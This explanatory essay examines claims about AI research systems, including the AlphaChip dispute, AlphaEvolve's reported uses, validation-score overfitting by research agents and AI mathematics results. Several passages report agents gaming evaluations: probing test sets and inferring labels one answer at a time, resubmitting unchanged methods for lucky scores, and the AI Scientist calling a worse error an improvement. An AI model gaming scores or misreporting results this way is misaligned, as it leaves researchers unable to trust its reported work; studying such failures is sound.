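In a 2021 paper in Nature, Google researchers reported that their method took under six hours to produce chip layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They also reported that it beat the academic layout program RePlAce and simulated annealing, an old search method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse layout, but less often as the search goes on. An earlier version, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), describes training the network on 20 blocks of TPU designs before adapting it to each of five new blocks.

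Other researchers couldn't repeat the comparison exactly because the TPU designs are proprietary. A 2022 study inside Google found that well-implemented annealing did better than the Nature method. A group at the University of California, San Diego, then rebuilt the missing parts of the system and tested it on public designs. It did not consistently beat older methods.

In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that Cheng, Kahng and colleagues had not run the method as the Nature paper described it. The group answered in a revised version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). The table shows how they responded to the main technical objections.

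| Google's objection | Change in the new tests |
|---|---|
| The network had no earlier training on other chips | They used the trained network that Google released in August 2024, and also trained their own |
| They used too little computing | They ran 256 processes to collect training data, up from 26 |
| Training may have stopped too early | They doubled the number of training rounds from 200 to 400, and made up to two more attempts on the largest designs |
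| The test chips used outdated technology | They added designs for 7-nanometre manufacturing, the technology of Google's own example |

Google had used 512 collection processes, but its researchers had written elsewhere that extra processes only speed up training. Cheng and colleagues also improved the annealing program, which reached a proxy cost up to 26% better in the same time and with a quarter of the computing resources. They concluded that annealing and human designers still did better than AlphaChip while using far fewer resources.

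The wire lengths after full routing are more mixed. On a small processor called Ariane, the annealing layout had about 14% less wire than the best AlphaChip version, but on a larger design called MemPool it had about 3% more. A commercial chip-design program from Cadence used 8% to 30% less wire than AlphaChip on all three designs compared.

These tests only partly reproduce the Nature paper's work. As of November 2025, Google had not fully released the paper's data and code. A network trained on 20 TPU blocks may do better on the next TPU than on an unrelated public design, and nobody outside Google can test this. The results are strong evidence against a general claim that AlphaChip beats older methods, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it does so on TPUs.

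Markov (2023), a specialist in chip layout, compared the Nature paper with the two critical studies and concluded that errors in conduct, analysis and reporting had "substantially undermined" its integrity. One of his objections is that the six hours leave out training time on earlier chips. Goldie and colleagues replied that he hadn't disclosed that he helped write one of the two studies. Data Center Dynamics, in *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, adds that he worked for Synopsys, which it describes as a competitor. These are good reasons to check his analysis carefully, but they don't affect the measurements by Cheng and colleagues.

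In 2023, Nature attached a note to the paper to tell readers that its performance claims were in question, according to AIwire's *Google's Controversial AI Chip Paper Under Scrutiny Again* (2023). Nature later removed the note and, in September 2024, published an addendum in which the Google researchers clarified their methods.

### Does AlphaChip's use in TPUs settle the question?

Goldie and colleagues also point to AlphaChip's use in chips across Alphabet, Google's parent company, and its extension by outside chipmakers. In *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, Google DeepMind calls AlphaChip's layouts "superhuman". Google has used them in several generations of TPU and in its Axion processors.

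This use does show that AlphaChip can produce layouts good enough for working chips. Manufacturing a faulty chip is extremely expensive, so engineers check a layout thoroughly before committing to it. Google has also kept using the tool over several generations of chips, which suggests that its engineers find it worthwhile.

However, Google manufactures each block with only one layout, so a working TPU doesn't show whether annealing, a commercial program or a human designer would have produced a better chip. Google might reasonably keep a tool whose layouts are slightly worse if it saves engineers' time or fits well with its other software. Use by outside chipmakers is somewhat stronger evidence, since they had less reason to favour Google's method, but it still doesn't compare that method with the alternatives.

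Google could make that comparison without manufacturing any chips, by running AlphaChip and the alternatives on the same public designs with the same computing resources and publishing the results after routing. Communications of the ACM asked Google for benchmark results but received none. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told the magazine that nobody could say the claims were wrong, but that "the community has not been able to verify" them.

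### AlphaEvolve's uses in 2026

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues published a list of AlphaEvolve's uses at Google and among Google's cloud customers. Every figure in the table comes from Google or the customer, and the announcement doesn't cite an independent test of any of them.

| Use | Reported result | What the announcement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Spanner, Google's database | 20% lower write amplification | The effect on cost or speed |
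| Rules for what to keep in a cache (fast temporary storage) | Found in two days instead of months | How much better the rules are |
| Google's compilers | Software takes up nearly 9% less storage | The effect on running speed |
| FM Logistic, a logistics company | Routes 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 km a year | How many of its routes this covers |
| Klarna, a payments company | One large model trains twice as fast, with better quality | How it measured quality |
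| Substrate, a semiconductor company | Simulations run several times as fast | The exact speed-up |

Write amplification is the amount of data a database writes to storage divided by the amount the user asked it to save. If storing 1 GB used to require writing 10 GB, a 20% reduction brings that down to 8 GB. Less writing reduces wear on the storage hardware and frees it for other work, but the total saving depends on how much of Spanner's operating cost comes from writing. Similarly, the 23% kernel speed-up reduced total training time by only 1%.

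If FM Logistic's 10.4% gain in efficiency means that its routes became 10.4% shorter, the saving of 15,000 km a year implies that the original routes totaled about 144,000 km a year, or roughly 400 km a day. That is very little for a logistics company, so the result probably covers only a small part of its operations. The comparison is with the company's earlier routes, which Google describes as heavily optimized. The announcement doesn't include results from a standard route-planning program on the same problem.

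One result is further from real use. The announcement reports that a neural network for planning electricity flow found workable solutions in more than 88% of cases, up from 14%. But Kohli and Vahdat, in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems*, say the evidence that it could help stabilize power grids comes from simulations.

Cloud customers define the evaluator themselves, as Vuskovic and Nawalgaria explain, so they decide what counts as an improvement. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), a paper on using AI to design computer systems, predicts that this kind of work will become the researcher's main job as AI takes over the search for algorithms. The work includes defining meaningful problems, suggesting starting points and drawing lessons from the solutions.

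A customer is also best placed to run the comparison that these announcements lack. FM Logistic, for example, could assign each day's routes at random to its old method, AlphaEvolve's method or a standard route planner, then compare the distances driven. Randomizing would keep changes in demand from distorting the result, and including the standard planner would show whether the company needed a new algorithm or only a better existing one.

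## Can a validation score judge machine-learning research done by AI?

A validation score measures how well a trained model does on examples it didn't learn from. It can show that one model predicts better than another on similar data, as long as researchers allow for how many models they tried before choosing the best. It doesn't show why that model does better, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

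### Training, validation and test data

Researchers usually split their examples into three sets. They train models on the training data, compare them on the validation data, and keep the best one. They then run that model on the test data, ideally only once, to estimate how well it will do on examples that played no part in training or choosing it.

Machine-learning research is unusually easy to automate because the candidate is a program that trains a model, and the evaluator can run the program and score the model on the validation data. Testing a candidate doesn't require mixing powders or manufacturing a chip. Measures such as average error also change gradually, so a search can build on small gains. If a training run takes five minutes, an agent can try about 100 ideas overnight.

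### The best of 1,000 equally good models

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90%. On 10,000 validation examples, its measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003,

or 0.3 percentage points. Now suppose an agent trains 1,000 models that all have a true accuracy of 90% and make their errors independently. The highest of 1,000 values from a bell curve is on average about 3.24 standard errors above the middle, so the winner will appear to be about 91% accurate. The search seems to have gained a point, but the winner is no better than the others.

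In practice, the models share the same validation examples and tend to get the same ones wrong. An easy set of examples raises all the scores together, which doesn't favour any one model. Two models differ in score only because of examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models' mistakes were independent, these would be 18% of the examples. If they are only 2%, the part of the error in the scores that varies between models falls from 0.3 points to 0.1, so the winner's false gain is also a third as large.

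| Equally good models tried | False gain with independent errors | False gain when two models differ on 2% of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 points | 0.15 points |
| 100 | 0.75 points | 0.25 points |
| 1,000 | 0.97 points | 0.32 points |
| 10,000 | 1.16 points | 0.39 points |

The false gain grows slowly with the number of models, so an improvement of several points is probably real even after thousands of attempts, though one of 0.3 points may be entirely luck. The size of the validation set matters more, and with 100 examples instead of 10,000, the false gain would be roughly ten times as large.

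### Fresh test sets and limited feedback

A fresh test set removes the false gain. On 10,000 new examples, the winner would score about 90%, give or take 0.3 points. But if the researchers run all 1,000 models on the new examples and report the best score, those examples become a second validation set.

Reusable-holdout methods let researchers use the same data many times by limiting what each score reveals. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a version of one such method, the ladder. After each submission, the agent learned only whether its new model beat the previous best. It could make up to 50 submissions and stopped after seven improvements.

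The first of the 50 submissions always counts as an improvement, so there are about 14 million ways to place the other six improvements among the remaining 49. The agent's seventh improved model must therefore be one of that many possible models, and a single guarantee can cover them all. With 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence across all seven improvements, the seventh model's measured accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy, and the first model's is within 2.4 points. A sharper calculation cuts these limits by up to half when accuracy is high.

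On eight datasets, the agents did at least as well with this limited feedback as with full scores. Even with full scores, the validation results stayed close to those on data the agents never saw, after several hundred rounds.

Bertran and colleagues suggest that this is because good strategies can be described briefly. They had a language model summarise each strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), then gave the summary to a new agent that had the training data but not the validation data. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent's model matched the original or came within 5% of it. A summary that short can carry very little information about individual validation examples.

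The researchers then gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. New agents working from summaries reproduced none of these 38 results, but they reproduced 58 of the other 64. Trying to reproduce a result from a short description is therefore a useful test for overfitting.

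Research by humans shows a similar pattern. Bertran and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy was lower on the new images, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over.

### Agents in Kaggle competitions

Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. MLE-bench tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions and checks whether they would have won medals. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran agents for 24 hours on a subset of these competitions. As one agent searched, its validation results kept improving, but its test results levelled off and then dipped slightly.

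The researchers also calculated that the share of runs winning a medal would have risen by 9 to 13 percentage points if each run had submitted the candidate with the best test score instead of the best validation score. Better selection could not achieve the full gain in practice, because the best test score among many candidates is partly luck.

Toledo and colleagues attributed the gap to overfitting. Many of the same researchers revised this explanation in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). Earlier agents had split the data and reported their validation scores themselves, so a candidate could win because it got an easy split or because a bug gave it a perfect score. AIRA2 instead scores every candidate on the same hidden 10% of the labelled data and uses another 10% to make the final choice.

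With this change, AIRA2's average position on the Kaggle leaderboards rose from the 72nd percentile after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours. Without it, the agent stayed at about the 57th percentile over the same period. This fits the calculation above, since scoring every candidate on the same examples makes most of the error common to all of them. Choosing the final model with the search data worked nearly as well as choosing it with the untouched data, so the agents had probably not memorised the search data. The change also meant that the agents no longer did the scoring, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from the fixed split.

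The solutions AIRA2 selects still score about 4 percentile points lower than those it would get by choosing on test score. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that newer coding agents also have a selection gap, and that part of it is unavoidable noise.

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, gives agents 24 hours on each of 29 research tasks and ranks them on hidden test scores. It found only a weak relationship between a model's number of submissions and its test results. The share of rounds in which agents only adjusted the settings of an existing method ranged from 7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

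### Scientific software scored on public benchmarks

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, a Google system that uses a language model and tree search to improve scientific programs. One task was to combine measurements of gene activity in single cells from different laboratories, removing the distortions each laboratory introduces while keeping the biological differences.

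The researchers ran the search and chose the best program on one dataset, then scored that program on a public benchmark with about 1.7 million cells from other datasets. Of 87 methods they developed this way, 40 beat every published method on the benchmark's leaderboard. Luck during the search can't have inflated these scores, although picking the best of the 87 introduces a small selection effect.

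That method, which scored 14% higher than the best published one, combined two existing methods, ComBat and BBKNN. The researchers confirmed that this step was critical to the improvement by changing it by hand in both their own program and the published version of BBKNN. They also showed that ERA could beat published methods whose settings had been carefully tuned, so the gain didn't come just from extra tuning. Few of the studies discussed here test their explanations and baselines this carefully.

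ERA's forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States had an average error score of 26, compared with 29 for the official forecast, which combines the work of many expert teams. For each forecast, ERA chose a model using data from the preceding six weeks. But the researchers ran this study after the fact, with the data available on 1 May 2025, while the expert teams forecast live. ERA may therefore have had more complete data, and forecasting a season live would be a stronger test.

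### Did autoresearch's gains carry over to a larger model?

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reported results from autoresearch, a tool that lets an agent edit the code for training a small language model. Each training run lasts five minutes, and the agent keeps a change if it lowers the validation loss. The loss is measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of unseen text.

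According to *Karpathy Agent Portends AI Final Boss Battle*, Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied them to a 24-layer model. The larger model's training time fell about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026).

This is good evidence that at least some of the gains were real, because both the model and the measure had changed. The leaderboard for nanochat, Karpathy's training project, records how long a model takes to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of language tasks called CORE. Validation loss doesn't always track the CORE score. Between the first two nanochat records, the loss improved from 0.74833 to 0.74504, but the CORE score fell from 0.2585 to 0.2578, a difference small enough that it could be noise.

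The 11% covers all the changes together, so it doesn't show which ones still helped at the larger size. The larger model was also only twice as deep and trained for under two hours. A five-minute limit can favour changes that speed up early learning but harm a longer run, so a company training a much larger model would need to test all the changes again.

The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. The faults the agents found included a missing scaling factor in the model's attention mechanism and, in another part, a lack of regularisation, a standard guard against overfitting. Fixing such faults is useful, but code without them would have left less room for improvement.

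In about 10,000 runs on a similar speed contest, Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at adjusting settings and combining methods but struggled to come up with new ideas. They needed new human records to keep improving. A simple search often works well on such problems. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 tasks, and one that simply kept each improvement it found did almost as well as the best tree search.

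### Alignment research with a single score

Anthropic has tested agents on a problem from AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems behave as intended. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

(new model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

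For example, if the weak model is 60% accurate and the strong model trained on correct labels is 80% accurate, a new model with 70% accuracy scores 0.5. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000.

The agents could submit predictions for the test data as often as they liked, so the test data effectively became a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds (the numbers that control randomness in training) and kept the model that happened to score best. Others worked out the correct labels for individual examples by changing one answer at a time and checking how the score changed.

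Results on new problems were mixed. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried a third method on a chat dataset with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Even a test set from a different source can fail to expose a shortcut that also works there. On the mathematics data, agents noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct. Methods that used such patterns also did well on the separate, harder test questions. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend searching for methods on several datasets and testing them on entirely new ones.

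*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used a stronger design. Its agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in small open models. The score for each behaviour combined three to five benchmarks, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly harmed general ability. They also kept another benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten behaviours, the method that ranked first in the search also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

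The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods. That meant it was no longer a fair test, so they evaluated the chosen methods with Petri, an automated audit they had not used in the selection. These methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison and also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers. But each agent result is the best of about 150 methods, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases it upwards. The humans also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The experiment shows that agents can find good methods cheaply, but not that they would beat researchers who had the same chance to experiment.

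In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agent was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so the 65% probably overstates the improvement somewhat.

### Random variation between runs

Training the same model twice usually gives slightly different scores, because the starting values and the order of the examples are random. An agent can therefore get a better score without improving its method. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

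Training each method several times and comparing the averages makes it easier to tell a real improvement from random variation between runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 points across runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.28 points, so a gain of 0.3 is weak evidence of an improvement. With five runs of each method, the standard error falls to 0.13 points, and the same gain is much more convincing. This takes five times as much computing, so a search can repeat runs for only its most promising candidates.

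### Models that AlphaEvolve improved

Besides speeding up Gemini's training, AlphaEvolve has improved machine-learning models. Novikov and colleagues report three such results in their May 2026 announcement but do not describe how they tested them.

The first is DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing. The new version led to 30% fewer errors in detecting variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference. This result is more convincing if the test counted many errors. If the old version made 1,000 independent errors, picking the luckiest of 1,000 equally good versions would reduce the count by only about 10%. If it made 100, the same selection could account for the 30% reduction.

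The second is the power-grid network mentioned earlier. The share of cases where it found a feasible solution, meaning one that respects the grid's physical limits, rose from 14% to over 88%. That jump is too large to be luck on any reasonable test, since even 100 cases would give a standard error of less than 5 points. But the aim is to meet demand cheaply, and a feasible solution can still be expensive.

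The third result is a 5% increase in accuracy at predicting the risk of natural disasters. The figure combines 20 categories, including wildfires, floods and tornadoes, so accuracy may have fallen in some of them. It is also unclear whether 5% means a rise from 80% to 85%, for example, or from 80% to 84%.

### A real gain with the wrong explanation

The AI Scientist, which Chris Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024, proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. One of its papers was about a small diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise. The system split the model into two branches and let it learn how much weight to give each. On a set of points in the shape of a dinosaur, this reduced the error by 12.8%, from 0.989 to 0.862.

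According to the paper, one branch handled the overall shape and the other the local detail. Lu and colleagues doubted this, because little in the code would make the branches divide the work that way. They thought the model was more like a mixture of experts, a common design in which a network learns how to share work among its parts. Giving both branches the same input could test the paper's explanation. If the gain remained, the special input for local detail could not be its cause.

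The same paper called an increase in error from 0.090 to 0.093 on another dataset a 3.3% improvement, although lower is better. The score was correct in both cases, but the system misinterpreted it.

Two changes made at once can also hide the cause of a gain. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents working on the autoresearch task widened the model from 512 to 768 units, and the loss fell by 0.0036 bits per byte. In this code, widening the model also changes the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the model. The gain might have come from the extra width, the new learning rate or both. Training the 512-unit model with the new learning rate would help separate the two effects.

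### Unequal computing and different measures

A comparison can be misleading if one system uses far more computing than the other. After 24 hours, the best version of AIRA2 reached the 81.5th percentile on the Kaggle tasks, compared with 72.7 for its strongest rival, CobraAgent. But AIRA2 used eight graphics processors and CobraAgent used one. After three hours, when AIRA2 had used the same 24 processor-hours as CobraAgent's full run, it was at 71.7, about equal to CobraAgent.

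Which system ranks higher also depends on the measure. After 24 hours, CobraAgent had won a medal in 79% of its runs, compared with 72% for AIRA2, but AIRA2 had the higher gold-medal rate, at 41% compared with 17%.

### Research questions without a score

Many research questions don't come with a validation score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave leading agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' results and rejected both. Two papers are a very small sample, although a second model and setup failed in the same way.

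In a larger test, nine agents wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that only 21 of the 135 follow-ups passed the checks for research integrity, such as whether the reported numbers came from recorded results and whether the described method matched the code. None of those 21 also met the standards for completeness and scientific quality. The grader, GPT-6 Astra, assessed each paper four times, but it is a language model, so its verdicts are less certain than a measured loss.

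## Does a high score bring the understanding scientists wanted?

Even a correct score, achieved without exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, may not give scientists the understanding they wanted. A search in mathematics may produce a better number, a pattern that works for problems of many sizes, or an explanation of why the answer is what it is. An evaluator can confirm a number and test a pattern on many cases, but no evaluator can reliably identify an explanation.

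### Spheres around a sphere

The kissing number in *n* dimensions is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the spheres are circles and the answer is 6. Seen from the middle, the centres of any two outer circles must be at least 60 degrees apart, so at most six fit in a full turn. This argument both gives the answer and explains it.

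The 60-degree rule holds in every dimension. Each outer sphere has a vector from the middle to its centre, and all these vectors have the same length. Two outer spheres don't overlap if the inner product of their vectors (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) is at most half the squared length.

One simple pattern always satisfies this rule. It consists of every vector with two entries equal to 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. Each vector has a squared length of 2, and any two different vectors have an inner product of at most 1. There are 2*n*(*n* − 1) of them, which makes 12 in three dimensions, 24 in four and 40 in five. The first two are the exact kissing numbers, and nobody has found more than 40 in five dimensions. But in 11 dimensions the pattern gives only 220, far below the record.

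The pattern also doesn't explain why a 13th sphere can't fit in three dimensions. In 1694, Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed whether one could fit, and mathematicians needed more than two centuries to prove that the maximum is 12, according to *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Mathematicians know the exact kissing number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24.

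The record lower bound for the kissing number in 11 dimensions stood at 582 for roughly 40 years. The mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov raised it to 592 in 2022, and AlphaEvolve found 593 in May 2025. By May 2026, AI agents on the public platform EinsteinArena had reached 604. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) still gave 604 as the record in September. The best upper bound that Georgiev and colleagues list is 868.

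### Davis's objection to the 593rd sphere

Davis calculated that the step from 592 to 593 closed about 0.36% of the gap to the upper bound. He objected that the earlier methods seemed more interesting and more likely to lead to further results. He didn't base this objection on the size of the gain, since mathematicians have been excited by smaller ones.

Ganzhinov's 592 came from a general study of symmetry. HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds* reports that the same work gave records of 510 in dimension 10 and 1,932 in dimension 14. Dimension 11 takes up one paragraph of the 26-page paper. Symmetry helps explain how so many vectors can obey the rule at once. In the simple pattern above, for example, you can turn any vector into any other by reordering its entries and changing signs, so if one vector is far enough from all the rest, every vector is.

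Davis also praised an optimisation method by David de Laat and Nando Leijenhorst. He thought it was a second way to reach 592, but it gives upper bounds. This mistake doesn't weaken his argument, because mathematicians learn something about every possible arrangement from an upper bound.

AlphaEvolve's evaluator measured only how much the spheres overlapped, so a highly structured arrangement of 593 spheres would have received the same score as an accidental one. The result proves that 593 spheres fit but doesn't show why.

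AlphaEvolve's result on another problem supports Davis's view that well-understood methods are easier to reuse. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*, such as 0, 1, 4 and 6 for *n* = 6. Its score is the square of the set's size, divided by *n*, and lower is better. The example scores 16/6, or about 2.67. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the record of 2.6571 without advice, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers gave it code for Singer difference sets, an existing mathematical construction.

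### The case for the extra sphere

The size of a gain is a poor guide to how much people learn from it. Yang and colleagues used Qiushi Engine, a system of AI agents, to find new records in 19 different dimensions. In dimension 25, the record rose by only one sphere, from 197,579 to 197,580, but the gain came with a good explanation. The system found that moving a layer of 552 points together, with the angles between them fixed, made room for one more point. In dimension 48, it enlarged one family of lines and used it to set records in all seven dimensions from 49 to 55.

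A numerical arrangement can also be a starting point for an explanation. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* describes how agents on EinsteinArena started with 594 spheres that still overlapped very slightly. One agent switched to a smoother score and reduced the overlap from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. It then found that most of the inner products were close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1, and rounding them gave an exact arrangement.

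Agents reached 600 spheres in a similar way. One agent compared the arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres and found that they all shared the same 496 vectors. This suggested looking for exact constructions in a larger algebraic space, and that search led to 604 spheres. Yang and colleagues report that another multi-agent system, the Station, has since produced exact arrangements of 604 points and theorems about their structure.

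In dimension 12, mathematicians found a larger arrangement of spheres by studying the structure of known ones. Most known arrangements of 840 spheres consist of two blocks of 60 vectors each and 720 vectors that link them. Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun (2026), in *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12*, kept the 720 fixed and showed that 48 of the vectors in each block could vary continuously. They used this freedom to choose better starting points for a numerical search, which found a place for an 841st sphere.

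These cases are a reasonable defence of AlphaEvolve's 593. A record gives people and other systems something to study, and AlphaEvolve can produce many records easily. But someone still has to study them, and the score doesn't show which ones will be worth studying.

### Nikodym sets in three dimensions

Tao learned more from one of AlphaEvolve's weaker constructions than you would expect from its score. The task was to find small Nikodym sets, as in the experiment with hints, but in a three-dimensional space with *p*³ points. AlphaEvolve built a promising set from complicated surfaces defined by equations with high powers. Deep Think, the Google reasoning system that analysed AlphaEvolve's Kakeya sets, had trouble with these surfaces.

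The mathematicians simplified the construction by hand, using surfaces with lower powers and some ideas from probability. Their version leaves out about 2.44 *p*² log *p* points, which improves on the best earlier construction. It also extends, with a proof, to every higher dimension. Tao wrote a separate paper about it. Georgiev and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's set as "not optimal" but "a great jumping-off point for human intuition".

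AlphaEvolve's work on the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, a problem about sums linked to Kakeya sets, led to a second paper by Tao. This time AlphaEvolve ran in search mode, so its programs were hard to interpret, but Tao could analyse the constructions themselves. Few users can learn as much from such constructions as Tao can, so a typical user may learn less than these two papers suggest.

### Why some evolved programs are easier to read

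Reading the last program from AlphaEvolve's search mode doesn't explain the result, because that program may have only slightly adjusted what earlier programs built. The constructions themselves can be just as hard to understand. In the Kakeya needle problem, AlphaEvolve's arrangements of triangles looked irregular, while Keich's arrangement repeats the same pattern at different scales.

In generalizer mode, a trick that helps at only one size adds little to the average score. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve generalised better when they showed it previous solutions only for small sizes. They call this "less is more" and think it encourages more fundamental ideas, probably because a few small examples leave less detail to copy.

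A readable program is also easier to correct. On the needle problem, the researchers asked for short, human-readable programs. The ones AlphaEvolve adapted from Keich's construction did noticeably worse just above powers of 2. Pictures showed that these programs placed one triangle far from the others, and another prompt partly fixed this.

The mathematicians whom Bäuerle and colleagues studied rarely tried to read whole programs, which could run to more than 1,000 lines. They relied on the score chart, the constructions and pictures of them. One left an experiment running, hoping simpler solutions would appear. Another couldn't tell whether a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy", and the score would have been the same either way.

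### Grading simplicity

AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade programs for simplicity. These grades may help a person choose among programs with equal scores, but they are a proxy, and a search that optimizes for them may find an exploit. A program can look simple because it has neat names and reassuring comments, or because a library does all the difficult work. One user in Bäuerle and colleagues' study found a program that had created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. A search that finds tricks like this could also find wording that raises the simplicity grade.

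Program length is easy to measure exactly, but as Davis pointed out about FunSearch, a short program may try every possibility, which explains nothing. A better test is to run the program on problem sizes that the search never used. This test is hard to fake and shows whether the pattern continues, though it doesn't show why.

Another test is to give a short description of the method to a person or a fresh model and ask them to rebuild the result, as Bertran and colleagues did with machine-learning strategies. If they succeed, the description contains the important steps. But people can follow steps without knowing why they work, so this test doesn't measure whether the description explains the result either.

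### "AlphaEvolve-hard" problems and quick counterexamples

Georgiev and colleagues suggest that failures could be informative too. Researchers could run AlphaEvolve on large classes of bounds and conjectures and label the ones it fails on "AlphaEvolve-hard". Mathematicians could then spend their time on those problems, which probably need a new idea.

The label would depend heavily on who ran the search and how. Difference bases would have had it only until the researchers supplied the code for Singer sets. In 11 dimensions, a failure to get past 593 spheres would have revealed little about the problem, since other agents reached 604 a year later. A useful label would have to include the system, the budget and the advice given, and be updated regularly.

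Tao has also described using AlphaEvolve to look for counterexamples quickly, which can be valuable even if nobody learns anything from the program. Suppose a mathematician sees 12, 24 and 40 in dimensions three to five and guesses that 2*n*(*n* − 1) is the kissing number in every higher dimension. In six dimensions the formula gives 60, but 72 spheres fit. A search that found even 61 would refute the guess, and the mathematician could drop it before spending weeks on a proof. If the search found nothing, the guess would be only slightly more credible.

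### The Fields medallists' statement

On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using such problems as benchmarks. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy for achieving the primary goal of ...".

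They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for understanding, because a solution almost always required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. If a company can get the solution without this process, the solution no longer guarantees the understanding. They add that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate new methods or credit earlier work, and that students develop their skills by working on problems.

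The statement is mainly about language models that solve famous problems. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that it came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest. The argument applies even more strongly to searches like AlphaEvolve's, because a proof contains at least some reasons, unlike a list of 593 vectors. The signatories don't reject the technology. They say it could speed up genuine study, and Tao himself co-wrote the AlphaEvolve survey.

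In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but says that mathematicians want different things. Some value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, and others value problems mainly because they lead to understanding. Gowers doesn't want to call either attitude wrong. For mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, a better bound is closer to the goal itself than to a proxy.

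Gowers does agree that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64 have gaps of 1, 7, 19 and 37, the gaps between those are 6, 12 and 18, and the next gaps are all 6. He found that taking gaps *n* times always turns the *n*th powers into a constant row of *n*!. This didn't prove the theorem, but it later helped him understand polynomials much better. Someone who receives only a finished answer misses this kind of discovery.

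In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that standards of understanding have always changed. No single person can fully understand the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. On this view, a formally verified machine proof is one more tool. That is a good argument for using such results, but mathematicians also need to know why a theorem holds in order to adapt its method to a new problem.

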